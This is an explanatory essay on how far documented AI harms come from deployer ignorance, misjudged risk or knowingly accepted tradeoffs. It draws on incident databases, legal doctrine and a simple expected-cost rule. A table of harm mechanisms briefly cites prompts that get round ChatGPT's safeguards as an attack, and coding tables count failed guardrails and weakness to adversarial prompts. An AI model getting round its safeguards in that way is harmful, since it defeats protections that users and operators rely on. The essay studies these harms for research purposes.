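# How much documented AI harm comes from deployer ignorance and how much from knowingly accepted tradeoffs

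## Three states of knowledge and how to tell them apart

Researchers and journalists have documented many cases of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which screen job applicants, steer cars, answer customers and help to decide who receives public benefits. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather these reports. The reports usually make clear what went wrong, but they contain much less information about what the organisation running the system knew beforehand. It may never have thought of the danger, it may have considered the danger and underestimated it, or it may have estimated it about right and gone ahead because it judged the system worth having anyway. Knowing which of these is most common matters for reducing such harms, because better information can change the mind of an organisation that lacked it but does little to change the mind of one that already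 had it.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer of an AI system builds or trains it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the user is the person who interacts with it directly. When a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the triage nurse is the user. A company that runs its own product, as the makers of the large chatbots do, is both developer and deployer.

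The European Union's AI Act defines these terms similarly, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines deployers more broadly, so that individual users and attackers can also be deployers. Someone who clones a voice to swindle a pensioner is a deployer in that database. Intended harm needs a separate count, because adding swindlers to the deployers who "knew" would enlarge that group without showing anything about organisations that had some other purpose.

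### Unawareness, misjudged risk and accepted tradeoff

*Unawareness* means that when the deployer made its decision, it had not identified the kind of harm that later occurred. Suppose a bank installs a chatbot to answer questions about accounts. Its staff check for rude replies and leaked data, but nobody considers that the chatbot might invent a fee waiver. It does, and several hundred customers run up charges that they think will be waived.

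*Misjudged risk* means the deployer had identified the kind of harm but rated its likelihood or size well below what its own evidence supported. For example, a parcel company uses software to plan its drivers' rounds. The safety team lists fatigue as a hazard but marks it "rare", although one in eight drivers exceeded the legal hours every week in the company's pilot.

A deployer makes an *accepted tradeoff* when it understands the risk roughly correctly and goes ahead for some benefit. For example, a city benefits office buys a program that flags suspicious claims and stops payment on them. The office's trial shows that one flagged claim in five is honest, and that people whose payments stop fall behind on their rent. The managers read the trial report, agree with it, and switch the program on because it catches fraud.

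Whether a deployer knew about a kind of harm depends on how narrowly that kind is defined. Every deployer knew about "errors", but none knew about "an invented waiver of the overdraft fee". Lawyers face the same difficulty. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares liability rules across legal systems and finds that foreseeability is a common condition. It reports that in common-law countries even strict liability (liability without fault) requires that the defendant could foresee at least the type of harm. A workable definition is specific enough that somebody could have taken a precaution. "The chatbot states false terms and customers rely on them" meets that standard, because a bank could test for it without predicting the particular waiver.

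Whether a deployer misjudged a risk also depends on the evidence it had at the time. If it had good grounds for estimating a 1% chance of harm and the harm then occurred, its decision was still an accepted tradeoff. If the evidence supported a 20% chance, an estimate of 5% would clearly be a misjudgment and 18% clearly would not, but where to draw the line between them is a matter of judgment.

Unawareness needs a separate label, *deliberate ignorance*, when the deployer had reason to suspect a risk and avoided finding out. For example, a manager who has heard complaints might cancel the test that would show whether they were valid.

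### A rule for going ahead

A simple inequality shows how deployers in such different states can arrive at the same decision. Let B be the benefit that the deployer expects from the system, p the probability of harm as the deployer believes it to be, L the loss if the harm occurs, and s the share of that loss that the deployer expects to bear. The remainder falls on customers, claimants, passers-by or the public purse. Going ahead is worth B − s × p × L to the deployer and leaving the system off is worth nothing, so the deployer goes ahead when

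B > s × p × L

The product p × L corresponds to "risk" in the AI Act, which the European Commission page defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The inequality resembles the Hand formula in negligence law, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The Hand formula omits s because a court counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it, while a deployer considering only its own finances counts just its share.

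If B = 10 million, L = 100 million and the true p is 0.2, the total expected loss is 20 million, twice the benefit. A deployer that knew this and bore the full loss would stop. The table shows several ways it might not stop (money in millions).

| Deployer | B | s | Believed p | Believed L | s × p × L | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, bears everything | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | No |
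| Unaware | 10 | 1 | 0 | not considered | 0 | Yes |
| Misjudges the probability | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Misjudges the loss | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Accepts, bears 30 per cent | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Accepts, larger benefit | 25 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Yes |

A 30 per cent share is realistic, because a firm with assets of 30 million cannot pay more than that towards a loss of 100 million, whatever a court orders.

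A deployer may both underestimate a risk and bear only part of the loss. One that believes p = 0.12 and bears 60 per cent of the loss expects a cost of 7.2 million and goes ahead. Either correcting its belief or making it bear the whole loss would alone raise the expected cost to 12 million and stop the project. But a deployer that believes p = 0.05 and bears 30 per cent expects a cost of 1.5 million. Correcting its belief would raise that only to 6 million, and it would still go ahead. The code "misjudged risk" therefore describes what a deployer believed, but doesn't show whether a better belief would have changed its decision.

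The probability in the rule, p, covers the whole period of use and is easy to misjudge for a system that acts thousands of times a day. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that automation can make the chance of at least one bad outcome large even when the chance on each occasion is tiny. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one such answer reaches 20 per cent after about 22,000 conversations and 63 per cent after 100,000. A manager who sets p near zero because the rate is one in 100,000 has misjudged the risk, even though the rate is accurate.

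The inequality also leaves out attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with bets of equal expected value. One is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Each is worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone is indifferent between them. A cautious deployer may thus refuse a project that satisfies the inequality, and a bold one may take on a project that fails it, even when its beliefs are accurate. The inequality is therefore better for sorting reasons than for predicting what a particular board will do.

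### When acceptance is justified

In the last row of the table, the benefit of 25 million exceeds the whole expected loss of 20 million. The deployer would go ahead at any value of s, and on these figures refusing would lose more value than it saved. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the everyday example of driving, which exposes other people to a risk of injury that most people regard as reasonable. So a finding that a deployer knowingly accepted a risk is not by itself a criticism. The suspect cases are those where B is larger than s × p × L but smaller than p × L, because the project is then worthwhile to the deployer only because other people bear part of the expected loss. Even then, a public benefit that doesn't appear in the deployer's accounts might make the project worthwhile overall.

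Comparing total gains and losses does not settle who should bear a risk. Suppose the benefits office gains 25 million for taxpayers, and the expected loss of 20 million falls entirely on claimants, who are poorer and had no say. The net gain would be the same if the office fully compensated them. Someone who thinks the two situations are morally different must appeal to consent, need or fairness, none of which appears in the inequality. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a principle from the philosopher Lara Buchak that a person choosing for somebody else should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason, unless the other person's own attitude is known. On that view, a deployer should discount its gains more heavily when strangers stand to lose. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution also harms people, because forgoing a gain on someone's behalf deprives them of it. This disagreement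 is about ethics, so knowing p and L exactly would not resolve it.

### Coding a case

Coders classify up to two decisions separately in each documented case. The *launch decision* is the choice to put the system into use. The *continuation decision* is the later choice to keep using it after a credible warning, meaning one that named the kind of harm, came from somebody in a position to know, and reached the deployer. Many cases have no continuation decision, because the deployer stopped at once or no warning came. Separate codes are necessary because a deployer can launch a system without knowing about a harm and later continue knowingly. However, because a credible warning identifies the harm, continuation decisions can hardly ever count as plain unawareness, so a large share of knowing decisions among them is partly a result of the definition.

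Each code carries an evidence grade:

- A: an official finding, for example by a court, a regulator or a public inquiry.
- B: an internal document of the time, or the deployer's own admission.
- C: an allegation or a press report alone.

The grade rates the evidence of what the deployer knew, which is often weaker than the evidence of harm. A regulator may establish beyond doubt that a system injured someone, but if the only evidence of what managers knew comes from an unnamed former employee, the code gets a C. In their guide for editors of the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor similarly ask editors to distinguish in their wording between an allegation, an institution's admission and a formal finding, and to keep writing "alleged" after a settlement without admission. It makes sense to do the same here, so a settlement alone does not raise a C to a B. They also advise editors to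 leave their own interpretation of intent out of the incident description.

A case is coded "undetermined" when the evidence does not show what the deployer knew. Coding it as unawareness would be a mistake, because a deployer can know about a harm without leaving any public record of it. Knowledge is also easier to prove than unawareness. A single memo can show that a deployer knew, while proving that nobody had thought of a harm requires something like a full set of planning papers, which outsiders rarely see. For that reason alone, cases with a definite code will lean towards knowledge. Intended harm falls outside the three states.

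Most proof that a deployer knew about a risk comes from four kinds of evidence. Dated warnings are the clearest, provided they came before the decision and reached someone with a say in it. Test results are the best evidence of what information the deployer had about the probability of harm, and often the only way to tell whether it misjudged the risk or accepted it. Legal advice shows that the deployer had thought about the harm, and perhaps about its own share of the loss, but such advice is usually confidential. Earlier incidents are the strongest evidence when they involved the same deployer and the same system. An incident at another company, or a published study of a common flaw, shows only that the deployer could have known, unless something indicates that its staff had read about it.

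The American banking case *United States v. Bank of New England* (First Circuit, 1987) illustrates such proof. The bank had failed to report 31 large cash withdrawals by one customer. The judges observed that direct evidence of willfulness is rare and that juries usually infer it from the facts. The facts here included an internal memo from May 1983 about reportable transactions, a branch manual, the instructions printed on the reporting form, and an auditor's conversation with the head tellers. The prosecution also used the bank's conduct after August 1984, when investigators told branch staff that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank filed nothing until May 1985, and the court allowed the jury to treat this as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind. A coder should be more cautious about that inference, because inaction after a warning is strong evidence about the decision to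 continue but reveals less about what the deployer knew at launch.

### The legal ladder

Official findings often describe states of mind in terms that courts have long used. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute that many US states have adapted, has four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Judges also developed the doctrine of wilful blindness, which courts treat much like knowledge. The table compares these terms with the states defined above.

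| Legal term | What it requires | Nearest state | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Unawareness or misjudged risk | Unawareness of a harm nobody could foresee is not negligent |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded such a risk | Accepted tradeoff | A justifiable risk is not reckless |
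| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the result was practically certain | Accepted tradeoff | A known 20 per cent chance falls far short |
| Wilful blindness | The defendant believed a fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it | Deliberate ignorance | Suspicion and a failure to ask are not enough |
| Purpose | The result was the defendant's conscious object | Intended harm | Close match |

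In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a driver who knows the car's brakes are bad is reckless, and one who never had them checked is negligent. Misjudged risk doesn't fit neatly into either category. A driver who notices a squeal and decides it is nothing is aware of a risk, but not a substantial one. If the driver sincerely believed the brakes were sound, the likely charge is negligence, but a jury that doubts the driver's sincerity will call it recklessness. The classification therefore depends largely on whether a low estimate of risk was honest, which may be unclear from the documents of a company that wanted to launch.

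Repeating a small risk many times makes it harder to classify what a deployer knew. A deployer that accepts a one-in-100,000 chance of harm per conversation, and expects ten million conversations, can be practically certain that someone will be harmed, though it cannot know who. Whether it "knew" the harm would result depends on whether the court considers the single conversation or the whole programme.

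Deliberate ignorance, as coded here, is broader than wilful blindness as the US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, available on FindLaw). It requires grounds for suspicion and some avoidance of the answer, whereas the Court required a belief that the fact was highly probable and active steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold overseas, which lacked US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. A lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, but still ruled against Pentalpha because it had taken active steps to stay uninformed.

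Courts treat the wilfully blind as no less culpable than those who knew. The code instead classifies deliberate ignorance as unawareness, because it records what the deployer had found out and does not assign blame.

A coder has to work from the facts a court found and disregard the label on the judgment. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose also satisfies a requirement of negligence, so a company ruled negligent may have known everything. The labels are also inconsistent between countries: Erdélyi and Erdélyi found that the meanings of "fault", "wrongfulness" and "negligence" overlap and switch from one legal system to another.

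### When one team knows and the decision-maker does not

The discussion so far has treated the deployer as one person with beliefs and knowledge. In a large organisation, the engineer who ran the test, the lawyer who read the contract and the executive who approved the launch may never have met. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who is handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asked whether it makes five dollars. They have all the information they need, but they don't know the answer until they add up the amounts (the total is $4.94). Similarly, an organisation can hold every piece of a warning without anyone having put them together.

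American courts have two rules for deciding what a company knows. Under the older rule, the prosecution must show that one employee had all the required knowledge, which then counts as the company's. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. The trial judge in the Bank of New England case told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. The case was a weak test of the doctrine, because a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once let the matter go because the man making them was "a good customer".

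Accounts differ on how widely courts accept the doctrine. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, courts have widely adopted it but use it sparingly. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's article, says it appears sporadically, and Diamantis reports that most federal circuits apply the single-employee rule instead. He thinks both rules are bad. The single-employee rule lets companies spread information so thinly that nobody "knows" it, while the doctrine risks treating every scrap of information in the building as knowledge. He proposes a sliding test based on how much effort it would have taken to put the information together and how obvious the conclusion would have been to comparable companies. He also identifies a motive for deliberate ignorance. An internal audit helps a company prevent wrongdoing, but it can also produce the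 knowledge that turns lawful conduct into a crime, so a company may be safer in court without one.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put numbers on the effort of finding out. For any proposition, such as "our system fails on dark skin", he considers every procedure by which the company could check it. Each procedure gets a score:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

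T is the expected time or cost of the check, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the chance that the check gives a wrong answer. The company's knowledge score for a proposition is the score of its best available procedure for checking it. The company counts as knowing the proposition if the score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. A third measure, the epistemic capacity index, is the weighted share of all legally important propositions whose scores pass their thresholds.

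Suppose a test team has filed a damning result, τ is 10 hours, and a check has a 14.5 per cent chance of error. The score is about 0.78 if an executive could find and confirm the result in one hour, but about 0.03 if that would take 300 hours in an unindexed archive. With a threshold of 0.7, the company counts as knowing the result only in the first case, even though the document is in its files in both.

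Perrier then maps the scores onto legal categories. Actual knowledge requires that the company ran a reliable check. Constructive knowledge, which the law imputes to those who ought to have known, requires only that a good check was available. Wilful blindness is deliberately refusing a check that would have taken almost no effort and was almost certain to work. Recklessness is relying on a procedure despite evidence that it is unreliable. A low capacity index points to negligence. The scheme reflects a point that the court doctrines miss, which is that ignorance is harder to excuse the easier it was to remedy. The measurement is still undeveloped. There are no agreed values for the reference time or the thresholds, and the only trial was a toy simulation with two fictional firms and 62 invented documents. The score also measures what a company could have found out, so a deployer that had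 excellent search tools but never used them would score high and still be unaware.

Each case is coded by what was known to the people who made the decision or had the power to stop it. If only the test team knew of a result, the case counts as unawareness, because the decision-makers could not have considered that result when weighing B against the expected loss. This rule favours organisations with poor communication, and a court following the collective doctrine would decide some of these cases the other way. The coder therefore notes that others in the organisation knew, so that the cases can be recounted under the stricter rule. If the decision-makers had reason to suspect such a result and arranged not to hear it, the case is coded as deliberate ignorance.

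## What incident databases record about cause and intent

Three public incident databases list AI harms, and researchers have coded thousands of the entries by cause and intent. Most of the cause codes describe faults in a system or the way people used it, and most of the intent codes describe fraudsters and other malicious users, so the codes seldom show what deployers knew when they made the decisions that led to harm.

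### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit news articles they come across, though some run keyword alerts or search in other languages. The database also accepts academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors decide what counts as an incident and group the reports about it. Atherton and McGregor explain that the editors record documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim. An entry alone will therefore rarely support more than a C grade for what a deployer knew.

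People also choose the cases for the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which accepts submissions from the public and covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident, which begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". A program that wears down a workforce over five years does not fit that definition well.

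The third collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs largely automatically. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the events in which AI did harm ("incidents") or plausibly could have ("hazards"), and write the title, summary and severity rating. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The method inflates these counts, because the monitor may record an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event. The OECD says its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which could supply grade A evidence.

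All three collections rely on the press and miss much the same harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If a chatbot's shocking reply had a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, it would have a 53 per cent chance of entering the database, while a harm with a 50 per cent chance at each filter would have a less than 2 per cent chance. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

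It is hard to say whether these omissions make deployers look more or less aware than they were. Managers have years to notice a slow harm, so leaving out slow harms probably removes many cases in which they knowingly continued. But the databases also miss harms that nobody noticed, including the deployer, so they also leave out cases of ignorance.

Entries also vary widely in how many cases they represent, so a category's share of entries does not measure its share of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, which represented two cases. The twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, mainly because a few entries summarised a wider pattern.

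### Codes for cause and intent

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has produced several sets of codes for the AI Incident Database, whose *CSETv0* page shows the results for 100 incidents. Under "causative factors", coders marked 45 as failures of specification (the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted), 35 as failures of robustness (it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs) and 16 as failures of assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). The cause was unclear in 22, and an incident could have more than one code. These codes all describe the system, so an incident at a hospital that read a bad test report and carried on would get the same code as one at a hospital that never ran the test.

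The same page has a field called "probable level of intent", which is the closest thing in any of these databases to a code for deployer knowledge. Coders classed 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as "deliberate or expected" and 24 as unclear. The 4 per cent doesn't measure how often deployers accepted the harm, because an accident is defined as the system acting in an unexpected way. If a company launches a chatbot after correctly forecasting a low rate of dangerous replies, each dangerous reply is still unexpected when it comes. A coder could reasonably call it an accident, although the company had accepted the risk. The "deliberate or expected" group can also include incidents in which people wanted to do harm.

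Coders using a later CSET codebook, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, record whether someone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm. This separates intended harm from other harm, but doesn't distinguish between harm caused by unawareness, misjudged risk and accepted tradeoffs.

Other fields identify the organisations involved. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of documentation practices, lists developer and responsible-party fields in the AI Incident Database and an operator field in the AIAAIC repository. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches incidents to companies' securities filings, uses a single code for the organisation that provided or deployed the system. No study appears to directly code what deployers knew across a set of AI incidents.

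The main obstacle is that the evidence is private. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), an analysis of responses to incidents, observes that companies usually keep their engineering fixes and governance decisions in unpublished documents. Sidhu and colleagues list the records that would help an investigator judge an organisation's choices, including its register of assumed risks and how it approved the system, but news reports seldom contain either.

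### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

In CSET's most recent analysis, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from a close reading of more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those incidents were not a random sample, so she then tested the scheme on 200 chosen at random.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that turn photographs into fake nudes | Intentional |
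| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's wishes | Hateful speech in cloned celebrity voices | Intentional |
| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get round ChatGPT's safeguards | Intentional |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours | Unintentional |
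| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers who voided English tests after software flagged 97 per cent of recordings | Unintentional |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where it operates | Shift scheduling at Starbucks | Unintentional |

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5 per cent) to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 38 to 51 per cent for the database as a whole. Some incidents involve more than one mechanism, so the counts add up to more than 200. In another 48 incidents, she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders did not know whether someone had built a model to do harm or abused an existing one. Those cases leave open which actor meant to do harm, and they do not help to show whether a deployer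 foresaw a harm that nobody wanted.

Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum from truly unforeseeable harm to deliberate harm. Many incidents fall in between and come from negligence or "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Placing them with certainty would require knowing how developers and deployers made their decisions, and that information is generally unavailable. She therefore assumes that harm in edge cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

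This is a sensible rule for her purpose, which is to find out whom a countermeasure should target. But reading "unintentional" as "the deployer did not know" would badly distort an estimate of accepted tradeoffs. Suppose managers knowingly accepted the harm in 25 of 40 edge cases, but documents proving it have surfaced in only 5. Assuming ignorance wherever proof is missing would give 5 accepted tradeoffs, or 12.5 per cent, when the true figure is 62.5 per cent. This error always undercounts accepted tradeoffs, and Hoffmann gives no count of edge cases from which to correct it. Coding cases without proof as "undetermined" avoids the bias but leaves a large undetermined group.

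Even in a clear case, the single label "AI failure" can cover decisions made with different states of knowledge. The Arkansas program set hours of home care for disabled people and miscalculated them for more than 19 per cent of those enrolled. According to Hoffmann, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, despite continuing complaints. They therefore seem to have been unaware of the error at launch. Officials may have been deliberately ignorant when they kept using the program, if they saw the complaints as grounds for suspicion and avoided checking.

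Hoffmann says the failures show that evaluation and risk management are not yet effective enough, or that organisations do not use them enough. An organisation whose tests could not reveal a fault was probably unaware of it or misjudged it. One that skipped an available test may have been careless, deliberately ignorant or willing to accept the risk. Her data do not distinguish between these possibilities.

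### Whom the "intentional" label describes

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, also runs a tracker that applies its own codes to the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how it works. A language model, Claude Sonnet, reads the reports on an incident, summarises them and assigns the codes. A separate request then has the model rate the severity of the harm. Three of the codes concern causation:

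- Entity: whether the main cause was an AI system, a human or something else.
- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents. A model coded 416 as intentional (42 per cent), 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. It coded AI as the main cause of 699 and a human as the main cause of 281. It coded 958 as occurring after deployment, so the timing code barely distinguishes between incidents, and that code does not record when a manager received a warning.

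On the tracker's own site, which covers the whole database, the intentional share of incidents is about half. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The risk categories suggest that the rise reflects more malicious use rather than more reckless deployers. An earlier summary, the Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page, attributed 35 per cent of all incidents and 57 per cent of those reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

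An increase in scams can raise the intentional share of incidents even if deployers' behaviour doesn't change. For example, if accidents stay at 100 a year while scams rise from 50 to 150, the intentional share rises from a third to 60 per cent. Changes in press interest can have a similar effect. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that coverage shifts between themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

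Of the 988 incidents, 283 are in the category for malicious actors and misuse. If the model coded all of them as intentional, as the category's name suggests it should have, they make up 68 per cent of the 416 incidents coded that way. Some of the other 133 could involve deployers. The literal definition of "intentional" covers an accepted tradeoff, since a company can expect a harm as a result of pursuing profit. But the model could apply the code to a tradeoff only if a news report revealed what the company had expected.

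For at least 127 incidents, the entity and intent codes also do not show which person, if any, intended the outcome. These incidents must have both AI as the main cause and an intentional outcome, because 699 and 416 add up to 127 more than 988.

Errors by the language model are a smaller problem than gaps in the news reports, because even a perfect coder could not recover a fact that the journalist never learned. Mylius's early spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents, but that figure does not cover intent. The Repository now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

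### Failure modes in two larger studies

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. It excludes the OECD monitor because that database selects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand, training together on a tenth of the cases, coding the rest independently and settling every disagreement by discussion. They assigned each incident every failure mode that applied, so the counts for individual failure modes can add up to more than the total for a stage.

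| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use 86, poor training data 25, resource demands 3 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56, breach of contextual norms 36, weakness against adversarial prompts 19, failed guardrails 13, poor common sense 2 |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6, poor disclosure of the model's limits 3 |
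| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use 80, improper use 23, contested use 7 |

Malicious use, in which users intend the harm, appears in 40 per cent of the incidents, mostly as deepfakes for impersonation, political deception, pornography or fraud. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, in which most harms were not malicious. The growth of generative AI has therefore changed what "intent" mostly measures in these databases.

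Only "unanticipated use" directly records a failure of foresight. It applies when a developer did not anticipate a plausible use of its system, and it accounts for 6 incidents, or 1.2 per cent. This share is not an estimate of unawareness, because codes based on the technical or practical failure can conceal either ignorance or knowledge. Li and colleagues coded 56 incidents as hallucination, meaning that a system presented false information as fact, whether or not the organisation running the system had expected it. Incidents coded as "problematic data collection" may involve knowledge, since a company can hardly gather millions of people's data without knowing that it is doing so, although it may misjudge the harm or the law.

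Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database, and gave each one a single primary failure mode. The largest group, with 779 incidents, concerns the way organisations and people put AI to use:

- 398 breaches of contextual norms, such as an unsuitable chatbot in an app popular with children
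- 227 failures to comply with rules or governance requirements
- 146 designs that encouraged overreliance or made a system seem misleadingly human

Misuse and abuse account for 297 incidents, of which 228 are malicious use. Technical failures account for 196, including 128 failures of robustness or reliability and 47 hallucinations. The remaining 59 concern privacy and data handling.

These categories look more promising because many of them involve decisions by companies and schools, but they don't show whether a company broke a rule knowingly or because nobody there had read it. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a robustness failure and noted that no human had to confirm the alarm before the armed response. That code doesn't show whether the school knew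 how often the detector raised false alarms. They did not code who deployed each system, and they say their proposals for dividing responsibility come from other literature.

The failure modes are also hard to code consistently. Before discussing their disagreements, two coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on a random sample of 150 incidents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call their failure-mode findings provisional. The coders had most trouble separating breaches of norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Judging what a deployer knew would probably be harder still, because it requires inferring what someone was thinking as well as describing what happened.

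The four counts of intent or malice give very different shares:

| Source | Cases | Intentional or malicious | Share | What the code describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET codes, AI Incident Database | 100 | 4 | 4% | The system acted as someone responsible for it expected |
| MIT codes, AI Incident Database | 988 | 416 | 42% | The outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | 198 | 40% | A bad actor used generative AI to harm others |
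| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | 228 | 17% | Malicious use was the primary failure |

The differences come from the definitions, the kinds of AI, the years covered and the number of codes allowed per incident. None of the shares is an estimate of accepted tradeoffs.

### Starbucks and ShotSpotter recoded

Two of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm show how someone classifying incidents might try to fill in the missing information. Starbucks used software to assign shifts according to the number of customers it predicted. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann writes that the tool prioritized cost savings without regard for workers' need for predictable hours and incomes. She thinks it unlikely that the company deployed it to cause hardship, so she classes the harm as unintentional.

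That description fits unawareness if the people who chose the software looked only at labour costs and never considered how the schedules would affect workers. It fits an accepted tradeoff equally well, because software of this kind saves money by sending fewer people to work when the shop is quiet, and a manager who understood that could easily have seen that hours would become irregular. Starbucks would have kept the benefit while its employees bore most of the loss, so s in the earlier inequality would be small. A planning document that estimated the variation in weekly hours would show which explanation is right, but without one we can't tell.

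ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire, and Chicago's police began using it in 2016. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation of the six years after deployment, which found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers were slower to set out for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest.

If the department never considered the effect on other calls, it launched the system out of unawareness. If it considered the effect but expected far fewer alerts, it misjudged the risk. With a good forecast of the number of alerts, the burden was not hard to calculate. If each dispatch occupied two officers for 20 minutes, for instance, 70 dispatches a day would take about 47 officer-hours. If the department made this calculation and still thought faster responses to gunfire were worth the delay to other calls, it accepted a tradeoff, perhaps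 defensibly.

The decision to continue must be judged separately. The police presumably had their own response times throughout, but they may not have analysed them, and the evaluation appeared only after the period it studied. If an internal review from, say, 2019 reported the delays to the police leadership, the later years would count as an accepted tradeoff. The incident description alone is not enough to code either decision.

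### The widest possible bounds

The same uncertainty applies to all 89 of Hoffmann's AI failures. Let n be the number of cases, a the number in which documents prove an accepted tradeoff, and r the number in which they prove some other state. The accepted share must then lie between

a / n and (n − r) / n

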